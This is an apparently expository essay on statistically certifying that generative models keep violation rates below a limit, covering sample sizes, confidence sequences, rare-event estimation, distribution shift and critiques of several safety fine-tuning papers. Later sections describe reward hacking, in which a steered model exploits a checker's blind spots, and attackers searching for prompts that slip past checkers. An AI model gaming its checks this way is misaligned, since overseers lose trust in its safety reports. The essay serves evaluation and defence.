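Entesari and Fazlyab's main claim is that limiting how often safety degrades works better than limiting the average degradation. They define the average constraint, which keeps the mean of Δ_i below a limit, but none of their experiments uses it. The seven defences differ from their method in many ways besides the kind of constraint. Lisa, for instance, also trains on safety examples during fine-tuning, but uses only a tenth of its steps for them. It ended at 48.9 percent harmful replies in the first case, against 34.0 percent for their method.

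An experiment could test this claim on its own by keeping the gradient correction and the limit of 0.005, and replacing only the mean of max(Δ_i, 0) with the mean of Δ_i. It would then compare the two versions by the share of safety examples on which Δ_i exceeds 0.1. No table reports that share for any method, so it is also unclear whether the trained models met the 5 percent limit.

One appendix varies the training method while keeping the constraint. Replacing the gradient correction with a faster primal-dual loop raised the share of harmful replies from the smaller Qwen model from 30.3 to 38.0 percent for mathematics and from 32.4 to 34.6 percent for news, but made almost no difference for film reviews. This is some evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't test the choice of constraint.

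In another appendix, Entesari and Fazlyab vary the settings, again using the smaller Qwen model and SST-2. Raising α from 1 to 20 percent should permit much more degradation, but the share of harmful replies stayed between 30 and 32 percent. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also means that an operator can't use α to set how safe the model is, at least over this range.

Some of the other settings amount to further safety training. With β = 1, the ramp equals 0.9 for a safe reply whose likelihood hasn't changed, so the model starts far above the limit of 0.05. The correction then has to make safe replies more likely than under the reference model. The same happens at β = 10 for any τ well below 0.1. Raising τ to 0.2 left more slack than in the main experiments and gave the highest share of harmful replies in the appendix, 35.0 percent.

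The closest existing test of the claim is Peng and colleagues' comparison, scored on the chatbot's own replies, of Safe RLHF with RePO, which penalises only the positive part of the cost. RePO also did better than SACPO, a second method with an average constraint. With SACPO, 19 percent of Alpaca-7B's replies were unsafe, compared with 4 percent with RePO. RePO didn't gain this safety by making replies less helpful. Its replies scored higher than the original chatbot's on the reward model's measure of helpfulness, while those of the other two methods scored lower than the original's. But RePO is a penalty with no target rate, so nobody chose its 4 percent in advance, just as nobody chose the 34 percent here.

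## How many samples does it take to show that the limit holds?

If a test finds no violations, about 3/ε independent samples are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation probability is at most ε. A model whose violation probability is exactly ε produces n acceptable outputs in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a worse model does so less often. Suppose an operator accepts a model only after n clean samples, with n large enough that

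(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

If (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, a model that breaks the limit passes with probability at most δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε). For small ε, log(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and for δ = 0.05, log δ is close to −3, so n must be at least about 3/ε.

| Limit ε | Clean samples needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
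| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more. The operator can stop sampling at the first violation, because the model has already failed.

The zero-failure test also rejects many models that meet the limit. A model with a violation probability of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 299 samples without a violation.

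### Allowing some violations

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, extends the rule to tests that find violations. If k of n samples are violations, the upper bound on the violation probability is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. If 5 of 1,000 samples are violations, the observed rate is 0.5 percent but the upper bound is 1.05 percent, so the test doesn't show that a 1 percent limit holds. With 4 violations, the bound falls to 0.91 percent, which is enough to show that the limit holds.

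An operator who plans a larger test can tolerate a few violations and reject fewer good models. Each test in the table establishes a 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence.

| Violations allowed | Samples needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99% |

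The operator has to pick a row before testing. Suppose an operator plans to pass the model after 299 clean samples but, on finding one violation, extends the test to 473 samples and passes the model if there are no more. Under this procedure, a model with a true violation rate of exactly 1 percent passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of at most 5 percent.

### What counts as a sample

These formulas assume independent draws from the distribution that the limit covers. For a limit on all of a service's traffic, each draw needs a new prompt as well as a new answer. In the service described earlier, ten of a thousand equally common questions produce a fabrication half the time. A tester who picks 100 questions at random and collects 30 answers to each has 3,000 answers, which would be enough to establish a limit of 0.1 percent if the draws were independent. But the tester misses all ten bad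 questions about 37 percent of the time, and the answers then contain no fabrications even though the true rate is 0.5 percent.

If each prompt has its own limit, the operator has to test each one separately. With a limit of 1 percent, testing a thousand prompts would take 299,000 clean answers, or 299 per prompt. To be 95 percent confident that all thousand results are right, the operator would have to test each prompt at a δ of 0.05/1,000, which takes 986 clean answers per prompt.

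### Choosing a checkpoint and stopping early

Fine-tuning usually produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a violation probability just above 1 percent, and the operator tests each on 299 samples and releases one that passes. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent if the tests are independent.

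The simplest fix is to choose a checkpoint using any data, then test it on 299 fresh samples. The alternative is to divide δ by 20 and require 597 clean samples from every checkpoint.

Testing on fresh data no longer guarantees that a model over the limit passes with probability at most δ if the operator retrains after each failure and tests again until a model passes. One remedy is to give the first attempt half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. At a 1 percent limit, the first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 clean samples.

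Stopping a test when the result looks good causes a similar problem. An ordinary 95 percent bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong at one sample size fixed in advance. If the operator recalculates the bound after every sample and stops as soon as it falls below the limit, each calculation is another chance to be wrong. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops bounds that allow for this repeated checking. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability 1 − δ all of the intervals contain the true value. With ordinary intervals, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, that probability applies to each sample size separately.

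For yes-or-no data, a formula by Howard and colleagues gives an interval that extends on each side of the observed rate by

0.85 · √( (log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ)) / n ).

The log log term widens the intervals to allow for repeated looks at the data. It grows so slowly that the added width is modest, and the best of these confidence sequences stay less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals over a very large range of sample sizes.

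### Testing each prompt while the chatbot is in use

Mohandas uses a sequential test to decide which questions a chatbot should answer. The method, chance-constrained inference, draws answers to one prompt, and a checker marks each as valid or not. After n draws, the program compares the observed violation rate R̂ with the limit, using the radius

r = √( log(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).

- If R̂ + r ≤ ε, it certifies the prompt as feasible and returns the next answer the model generates.
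- If R̂ − r > ε, it declares the prompt infeasible and gives no answer.
- If neither holds after a maximum number of draws, the prompt is undecided and the program again gives no answer.

The printed formula for this radius is not time-uniform, although Mohandas presents it as such and credits Howard and colleagues for the construction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that R̂ misses the true rate by more than r at a given n is at most δ/log₂(2n). After 1, 2, 4 and 8 draws, this bound is δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4. A time-uniform guarantee built by adding the bounds at each doubling of n would need a total of no more than δ, but the total grows without limit. The radius itself is also too small, because if a prompt's violation probability is exactly one half, a classical refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval will eventually miss it with probability 1.

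The extra error is probably small over the 40 draws that the experiments allow. A valid radius would also require only a few more draws. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula can certify a prompt after 17 clean draws, and the formula of Howard and colleagues can do so after 24.

The experiments run Llama-3.3-70B with these settings on three groups of short factual and multi-step questions. The hard questions include some about future events, which have no known answer. The last column gives the smallest average that the printed rule permits.

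| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Reported average draws | Smallest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 | 17 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 | 12 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 | 7 |

Two of the reported averages are therefore impossible under the printed rule. The program may have used base-10 logarithms, which permit decisions after 7 clean draws or 3 violations but make the intervals too narrow. Whatever the cause, the experiments don't show how the published procedure performs.

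Mohandas reports no violations among the returned answers and says this follows by construction. But the construction guarantees only that the probability of a violation on a certified prompt is at most 40 percent. Mohandas also doesn't report the number of questions in each group, so a reader can't work out what bound a count of zero would support.

A limit of 40 percent is very loose, and the method needs far more draws at stricter limits. At 1 percent, it needs about 32,300 clean draws to certify a prompt. The zero-failure rule needs 299 at that limit and only 6 at 40 percent. The method needs more because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss, whereas rare violations vary much less.

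Chance-constrained inference also leaves the model unchanged. The answer it returns is another ordinary sample from that model, so a certified prompt has the same violation probability as before. The method lowers the overall rate of bad answers only by refusing some prompts. Before certifying a prompt, it checks at least 17 answers. If it returned one that passed, that answer could be bad only if the checker had made a mistake. Certification makes more sense when checking is slow or costly and many users ask the same question, because one test can cover all the later answers.

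The confidence level also applies to each prompt separately. If 10,000 prompts all had violation probabilities slightly above the limit, a test with δ = 0.05 could wrongly certify up to 500 of them on average.

### The probability that training returns a bad model

"Probably safe" can describe the training procedure instead of the model's outputs. Thomas and colleagues consider using chance constraints to prevent undesirable program behavior, but find them insufficient. The standard form assumes that the user knows the probability distribution of whatever is random, but users often don't. Versions that work from samples tend to need strong assumptions, such as convexity.

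They also object that each solution either has a low probability of causing harm or doesn't, and the user may never learn which. So they apply their own limit δ, described earlier, to the learning algorithm.

The objection about unknown distributions is weaker for a generative model, because an operator can draw as many outputs as computing time allows, though the mix of prompts may still be unknown. An operator can also combine the two kinds of limit by setting g, Thomas and colleagues' measure of bad behaviour, to q(V) − ε. Their reinforcement learning algorithm can already enforce a similar limit. If the user scores each outcome −1 if it is undesirable and 0 otherwise, the algorithm limits the chance of returning a policy that makes undesirable outcomes more likely than the old policy did.

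In 200 trials of the diabetes simulations, this algorithm never returned a dosing rule that increased low blood sugar, while a standard algorithm often did. The safer algorithm could find improvements with three to six months of data. By the zero-failure rule, no failures in 200 trials means, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure probability in those simulations is at most 1.5 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to chatbots in a method called HC-RLHF. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set, then works in two stages:

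1. Train the chatbot under a pessimistic limit. The mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below a threshold τ. The multiple allows for the risk that training exploits chance features of its own data.
2. Use the safety set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost, based on Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above τ, return "No Solution Found" instead of the chatbot.

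The limit applies to the mean cost, not the share of harmful replies. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons between replies, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. The training objective depends only on differences in cost, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. A threshold of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does the share of replies with a cost below 0, which was 97 to 99 percent for the three chatbots in the experiments.

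To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the runs returned a chatbot whose mean cost was above the threshold. Thirty independent runs without a failure would be just enough to show a failure probability below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. But these runs drew their training sets from one pool of data, so they were not fully independent. Every trained chatbot also passed the safety test, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones.

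A second experiment trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. On separate data, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. The pessimistic limit probably explains the difference, but one run per threshold is little evidence. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

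An operator could turn the safety test into a test of a chance constraint by replacing each cost with a yes-or-no verdict. If none of 4,000 replies were violations, the exact binomial upper bound on the probability of a violation would be 0.058 percent at 90 percent confidence. The t-distribution would be unsuitable because a sample with no violations has a standard deviation of zero, so the t-based bound would be zero after as few as two replies.

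### When violations are very rare

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small test can miss. The researchers gave five chatbots 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. After 10,000 random replies per request, 74 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. Some of the replies counted as harmful may be errors by the automatic judge. If all 10,000 replies to each request were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would still flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests.

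Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about a million ordinary samples. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution, r, that produces violations more often, and correcting for the change. The estimate is the average of

1_V(x) · q(x)/r(x), with x drawn from r.

Each sample is weighted by the ratio q(x)/r(x). If an output is 5,000 times as likely under r as under q, each appearance counts for 1/5,000. The weighted estimate is correct on average for any r that can produce every violation q can. In the ideal case, r makes all violations more likely by the same factor. If violations then make up half of the samples, about 100 samples from r give the same accuracy as a million from q.

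DIFFTILT, Khandait and colleagues' method for finding rare faults, comes from the same theory. Suppose 0.1 percent of scenarios are failures, and the tilt e^(βS), where S is the learned score, is on average 1,000 times as high for failures as for other scenarios. Then about half of the tilted model's scenarios are failures. DIFFTILT uses this to find one failure quickly, and a simulator confirms it. For a line of five cars that must all keep their distance, DIFFTILT found a failure in all ten runs, after an average of 10 to 18 simulations depending on its settings. FReaK, a competing search method, needed an average of 110.5. But on an automatic transmission, DIFFTILT found no failure for three of the ten rules, while FReaK found failures for all ten in fewer than nine simulations on average.

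*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. Turning DIFFTILT's search into an estimate would require accurate weights, but its sampler follows the tilted distribution only approximately. The weights could also vary enormously, since at β = 100, the setting for the cars, a difference of 0.1 between two failures' scores makes their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000. Khandait and colleagues add that a stronger tilt can magnify errors in the diffusion model.

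Weights are easier to calculate for language models, because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the chatbot by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They report that importance sampling from this version matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Their comparison is weakest at probabilities this low, because the ordinary estimates use 10,000 replies, which would include only one harmful reply on average.

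The main danger is a kind of violation that r makes rarer. Suppose a chatbot produces violations of kinds A and B, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The unsafe version produces A half of the time but B only once in a million replies, so each B has a weight of 100. A test with 1,000 replies will almost always contain no B, and its estimate will be about half the true violation probability. About once in a thousand tests, a B will appear and the estimate will be around 10 percent, which is 500 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is about 50 times that of ordinary sampling. A typical test doesn't reveal this, because its weights are all small and equal.

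Mixing in the original model limits how large the weights can get. If a coin toss before each reply decides which version writes it, no weight can exceed 2. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two versions' probabilities at every token. With equal shares, this limits the weight to 2 per token, so the limit for a 100-token reply is 2¹⁰⁰. They also switch back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, which stops the limit from growing further.

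*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that draws every token from the original model instead of the unsafe version. It regularly shifts the sampling effort toward unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in a violation. The method still depends on recognising such replies from their beginnings, so violations that follow innocent-looking beginnings may remain hard to find.

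Importance sampling can measure known kinds of violation with few samples, but it needs many to rule out unknown ones. Probabilities add up to 1, so a distribution that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely. If an unknown kind of violation becomes less likely, showing that its original probability is below one in a million takes at least the 3 million clean samples that ordinary testing needs.

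## When does a limit that held in testing fail in use?

A test of a chance constraint covers one model, sampled in one way, on one mix of prompts, with one checker judging the outputs. Changing any of these can push the violation probability above the limit. Even when nothing changes, the limit may protect users less than it seems to, because failures can be concentrated on a few prompts, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of outputs.

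### Failures concentrated on a few prompts

A model can meet an overall limit and still fail much of the time on some prompts, as in the earlier service where ten questions in a thousand produced all the fabrications. In the extreme case, an overall failure rate of 1 percent could mean that the model fails every time on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest.

An overall limit ε somewhat restricts how many prompts can fail often. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts whose own violation probability exceeds r is at most ε/r. With ε = 0.01, at most 2 percent of prompts can fail more than half the time, and at most 10 percent can fail more than a tenth of the time. An operator who wants at most 1 percent of prompts to fail more than a tenth of the time can therefore lower the overall limit to 0.1 percent. Establishing that limit takes 2,995 samples without a violation, instead of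 299. Users who send the remaining prompts are still unprotected. A separate limit on every prompt would protect them, but it needs hundreds of samples per prompt.

Limits on groups of prompts are a compromise. A group that supplies a share w of the traffic can have a violation rate of up to ε/w without breaking an overall limit of ε. If 2 percent of a chatbot's traffic is in Welsh, an overall limit of 1 percent allows half of the Welsh replies to be violations. To establish a 1 percent limit in each of 20 languages, with 95 percent confidence that all 20 results are right, an operator needs 597 samples per language without a violation, or 11,940 in total.

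Thomas and colleagues imposed a group condition on a program that predicts university grades from entrance exams. On data from 43,303 students, three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. Such errors can cancel in an overall mean. Thomas and colleagues' method kept the two groups' mean errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent. The condition limits a difference in means rather than violation rates, but like any group limit, it requires the user to name the groups in advance, and failures can still concentrate within one of them.

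### Repeated use

A limit of 1 percent per output allows a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 100 independent outputs. Likewise, an agent that completes a task in 50 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, breaks the rule at least once in about 40 percent of tasks.

The remedy is to set a limit for the whole period of use and divide it by the number of outputs, n, to get the limit for each output, ε. The probability of at least one violation in n outputs is then at most nε, whether or not the outputs are independent. To keep it below 5 percent over a million outputs, ε has to be 5 in 100 million. Establishing that limit by ordinary testing takes about 60 million samples without a violation, so the operator of a widely used chatbot usually has to accept some violations and plan for them.

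Dependence between answers changes how violations are spread across users. Suppose 1 percent of prompts always fail. A user who asks 100 different questions at random still has a 63 percent chance of a violation, but one who asks the same question 100 times has a 1 percent chance of getting only bad answers and otherwise gets none. Mohandas warns that very low sampling temperatures and caches shared between requests can also make answers depend on one another. If a service stores one answer and sends it to everyone, a 1 percent violation probability is a 1 percent chance that every user gets a bad answer. In a test, 299 copies of a stored answer count as one sample.

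When testing at the scale of use is impossible, an operator can try to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the violation probability of each query, p_i. If the model answers n queries once each, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)···(1 − p_n).

The largest p_i often contribute most of this risk, and a small test is unlikely to include the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the violation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

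−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They motivate this form with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, and fit the constants to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a violation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm has then shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

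The experiments used queries designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest violation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the probability of at least one violation were less accurate. Even with 1,000 test queries, they were typically off by a factor of about 20, while a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 300. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but understates the probability of a harmful reply in any wording.

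An operator can use forecasts this rough as a warning that a limit will probably fail at a larger scale, but not to certify that it will hold, because the true value could be 5 percent when the forecast is 0.5 percent. The forecasts also lack confidence bounds.

### Violations the checker misses

A limit on flagged outputs controls only what the checker flags. Mohandas gives the example of a model that fabricates 10 percent of its answers and outputs the same confidence for true and false ones. Filtering by confidence then accepts either all answers or none, so it can't lower the rate of fabrication among accepted answers.

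A fairly good checker can also become a poor one after steering. Suppose 10 percent of the base model's outputs are violations the checker detects, and another 0.5 percent are violations it misses. An operator reduces the detected share to 0.1 percent with the least change to the model. This tilt makes every output the checker passes 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 times as likely, including the missed violations. Their share rises to 0.56 percent, so the true violation rate is 0.66 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

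The increase is much larger if the operator also optimises a reward that is higher for the missed violations. The table uses the earlier reward formula with β = 1 and assumes that the reward for every missed violation is a fixed amount higher than the reward for every other output.

| Model | Detected violations | Missed violations | Share of violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |
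| Steered, no extra reward | 0.1% | 0.56% | 15% |
| Steered, extra reward of 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Steered, extra reward of 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Steered, extra reward of 5 | 0.1% | 45% | 0.2% |

All four steered models meet the limit of 0.1 percent on detected violations. The checker catches 95 percent of violations on the base model. An operator who assumed the same catch rate for the steered models would estimate a true violation rate of 0.105 percent for each.

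Rewards of this kind are plausible because a reward model and a checker may miss the same errors. A confident, detailed fabrication might receive a high reward and also pass the check. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, call the general problem reward hacking, in which a model learns shortcuts that raise the estimated reward and gives replies that only appear to match what people want.

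The remedy is to audit the steered model's unflagged outputs with a more careful method, such as expert review. The audit has to come after steering. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of unflagged outputs are violations takes 2,995 reviews that find no violations. A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches violations the first one misses.

### When the mix of prompts changes

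Let P0 be the distribution of prompts in testing and P the distribution in use. The model itself stays the same, so for any given prompt its outputs have the same distribution as before. The KL divergence between the two distributions of prompt and output together is therefore just KL(P‖P0). Sorting each prompt and output into "violation" or "acceptable" cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. If the violation rate was p in testing and is s in use, then

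s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log( (1 − s)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL(P‖P0).

The left-hand side is the same formula that gave the smallest change by which steering lowers the rate from p to ε. Here it gives the smallest change in the prompts that could raise the rate from p to s. With p = 0.01 and a shift of 0.05 nats, the largest s that satisfies the inequality is about 5.5 percent.

A modest change in the prompts can produce a shift of 0.05 nats. For example, the shift is about this size if one topic's share rises from 10 percent to 21 percent while the proportions within and outside the topic stay the same. The failure rate reaches 5.5 percent only in the worst case, in which 1 percent of the tested prompts always fail and those prompts become 5.5 times as common. If every prompt fails 1 percent of the time, changing the mix doesn't affect the overall rate. Limits per prompt therefore also protect against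 changes in the mix, as long as they cover all the prompts in the new traffic.

Operations researchers address this problem with an ambiguous, or distributionally robust, chance constraint. It requires the limit to hold under every distribution in a chosen set D:

P(V) ≤ ε for every P in D.

Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, build such sets from historical data. One of their sets contains every distribution within a given divergence of an estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review, reports that the ambiguous constraint is then equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the estimated distribution, with a stricter risk level ε′. For KL divergence and a radius of ρ nats, an operator can find ε′ by solving

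ε log(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) log( (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) ) = ρ.

The table applies both formulas to a limit of 1 percent.

| Largest shift in the prompts, ρ | Highest rate in use if the tested rate is 1% | Tested rate needed to guarantee 1% | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 299 |
| 0.001 nats | 1.5% | 0.62% | 484 |
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 0.16% | About 1,900 |
| 0.05 nats | 5.5% | 0.0025% | About 120,000 |
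| 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 0.000017% | About 18 million |

Once ρ is several times ε, the required rate is close to ε·e^(−1−ρ/ε), so it falls exponentially as the permitted shift grows. For a permitted shift of 0.05 nats, the required rate is one in 40,000.

Most of the added difficulty of a stricter limit is in verifying it. For a base model with a 10 percent violation rate, the ideal steered model needs 0.071 nats of change to reach 1 percent and 0.105 nats to reach one in 40,000. But testing for the lower rate takes 400 times as many samples, and training has to work with violations that almost never appear in a batch.

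The choice of set determines which changes the guarantee covers. A KL ball excludes kinds of prompt that had zero probability in testing, because the divergence is infinite if any of them has positive probability in use. A set based on total variation distance can include them, and the adjusted level is then ε′ = ε − η, where η is the set's radius. If η is as large as ε, no positive failure rate in testing is low enough, because a share η of the traffic could consist of new prompts that always fail.

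A set of distributions defined by Wasserstein distance can include new prompts but limits how far they can be from the tested ones. In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) show how to convert some chance constraints over such sets into an equivalent mixed-integer conic program. Some variables in these programs must be whole numbers, and solving time can grow very quickly with problem size. The method is for planning problems with explicit formulas. Applying the idea to a chatbot would first require a meaningful way to measure the distance between prompts.

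Jiang and Guan also consider sets that specify only the mean and covariance of the uncertain quantities. These sets need less data to estimate but can be very conservative. If a score has a normal distribution, its mean has to be 2.3 standard deviations below the threshold to limit violations to 1 percent. If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation, the mean has to be 9.95 standard deviations below the threshold.

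None of these methods determines how large a shift to expect. Jiang and Guan say that users can choose the radius to reflect their attitude to risk or derive it from statistical inference, in which case more data allow a smaller set. That inference covers errors in estimating a stable distribution, but a news event or a new group of customers can change the prompts by more than past samples would suggest. Regular tests on recent traffic are often more practical, although they detect a shift only after it has begun.

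Sahu and Wells use KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein sets to prepare language models for changes in users' preferences. Their method trains on the worst case within a fixed distance of the preference data. The KL version does this by weighting the training examples unequally. They report better results than earlier methods on mixes of preferences that were absent from training. But the training loss that their method makes robust is an average, so the method doesn't limit the violation rate.

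### Attackers choose their prompts

A low violation rate on ordinary prompts does not protect against someone who searches for prompts that cause violations. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give a harmful reply half of the time, and the others never do. The overall rate is one in 2 million, low enough to pass almost any test. An attacker who finds such a prompt has a 50 percent chance of getting a harmful reply on each attempt, and a 75 percent chance of getting at least one in two attempts.

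An ambiguous chance constraint doesn't help here. Sending only that prompt shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. For the limit to hold across a KL ball large enough to include that shift, the tested rate would have to be too low for any test to establish.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover only attackers who don't adapt. A language model wrote the queries from a fixed instruction, without seeing which earlier queries had worked. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. But their results show that even an attacker who doesn't adapt can have a high chance of at least one success by sending many queries, even when no single query works often.

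An operator can use an optimiser or a team of testers to search for prompts that cause failures before release. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and may miss others because it covers the wrong kind of attack. Testing on known attacks measures the failure rate for those attacks only, so each new method of attack needs a new test.

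Screening the replies depends less on predicting the prompts. If a checker catches every violation and the system refuses when no reply passes, a harmful reply can't get through, whatever the prompt. The checker is then the weak point, because an attacker can also look for prompts that lead to harmful replies it misses. Limiting the number of attempts per account slows this search.

### When the sampler differs from the one tested

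The earlier bound for imperfectly trained flow models applies to any sampler. If the sampler is within a total variation distance η of a distribution that meets the limit, its violation probability is at most ε + η. Small errors can add up over a long output. If each token's distribution is within 0.0001 of the intended one, the distribution of 500-token replies can be up to 0.05 away. With a 1 percent limit, the bound then guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 6 percent, although the actual probability may be much lower if the errors are unrelated to violations.

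A test on outputs from the actual sampler already includes the sampler's errors. The limit can fail if engineers later change the sampler, for example by raising the temperature, storing the weights at lower precision or using fewer denoising steps to save time. In the molecular docking experiment described earlier, the base model's failure rate was 42 percent with ten sampling steps and 80 percent with two.

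The safest remedy is to test the exact version that users will get and to repeat the test after every change. An engineer who knows a bound on η can instead aim for a violation rate of ε − η, but only if η is smaller than ε. A bound on the ratio of the two distributions is more useful for strict limits. If the sampler in use makes no output more than 1.1 times as likely as intended, the violation probability is at most 1.1ε, however small ε is.

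### Limits that steering cannot reach

An operator who steers a model by prompting may find instructions that work in a few test conversations and then fail in others. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, provide a way to measure how widely a method of control works. They treat a conversation as a control system, in which the user's prompts are the controls and some attribute of the output, such as its formality, is the quantity to be controlled. The test has three steps:

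1. Start from one conversation opening and draw m control prompts at random, such as requests for stories with different levels of formality.
2. Run the conversation for a chosen number of turns, measure the attribute of each final output, and record which of N bins it falls into.
3. Repeat this from k different openings, and keep only the bins that the outputs reach from every one of them.

The number of prompts follows from the same reasoning as the zero-failure test. If a bin has a probability of at least p, then m samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The probability of missing any of up to N such bins is at most N times that. Setting this bound to δ gives

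m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and GenCtrl also requires m to be at least N. With two bins, safe and unsafe, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test needs 368 prompts for each opening.

The number of openings needed depends on how many exceptions the operator will accept. A bin reachable from less than a fraction 1 − α of openings survives k independent openings with probability below (1 − α)^k, apart from errors in the first two steps. For α = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05 for both the size and the probability of the remaining error, the formula gives 57 openings.

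Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target after feedback.

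A model that can produce every level of formality may still not produce the level requested. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality range, but the largest still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

Image generators had similar problems. When the researchers asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5. The image models were worse at placing an object in a given part of the picture, and none could reliably cover the range of colour saturation. Some text tasks were much easier. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number, or for text of a given length.

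If a bin never appears, the test shows only that the sampled control prompts produce that kind of output with a probability below p. It doesn't show that the bin is unreachable, because a better prompt or fine-tuning might still produce that output.

A model can also pass this test and fail a chance constraint. Suppose the best available prompt produces an acceptable image 20 percent of the time. With p = 0.01, the acceptable bin counts as reachable, but 80 percent of the images are still violations. To meet a limit of 1 percent, the operator would have to screen the images and generate replacements for the rejected ones, fine-tune the model, or decline the request. If the limit is unreachable, the penalty weight λ typically keeps rising during fine-tuning while the violation rate stays above ε.

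Cheng and colleagues state that GenCtrl's guarantees do not transfer beyond the chosen control prompts, attribute and openings. An operator who tested a safety instruction only at the start of conversations needs a separate test of its effect after twenty turns.
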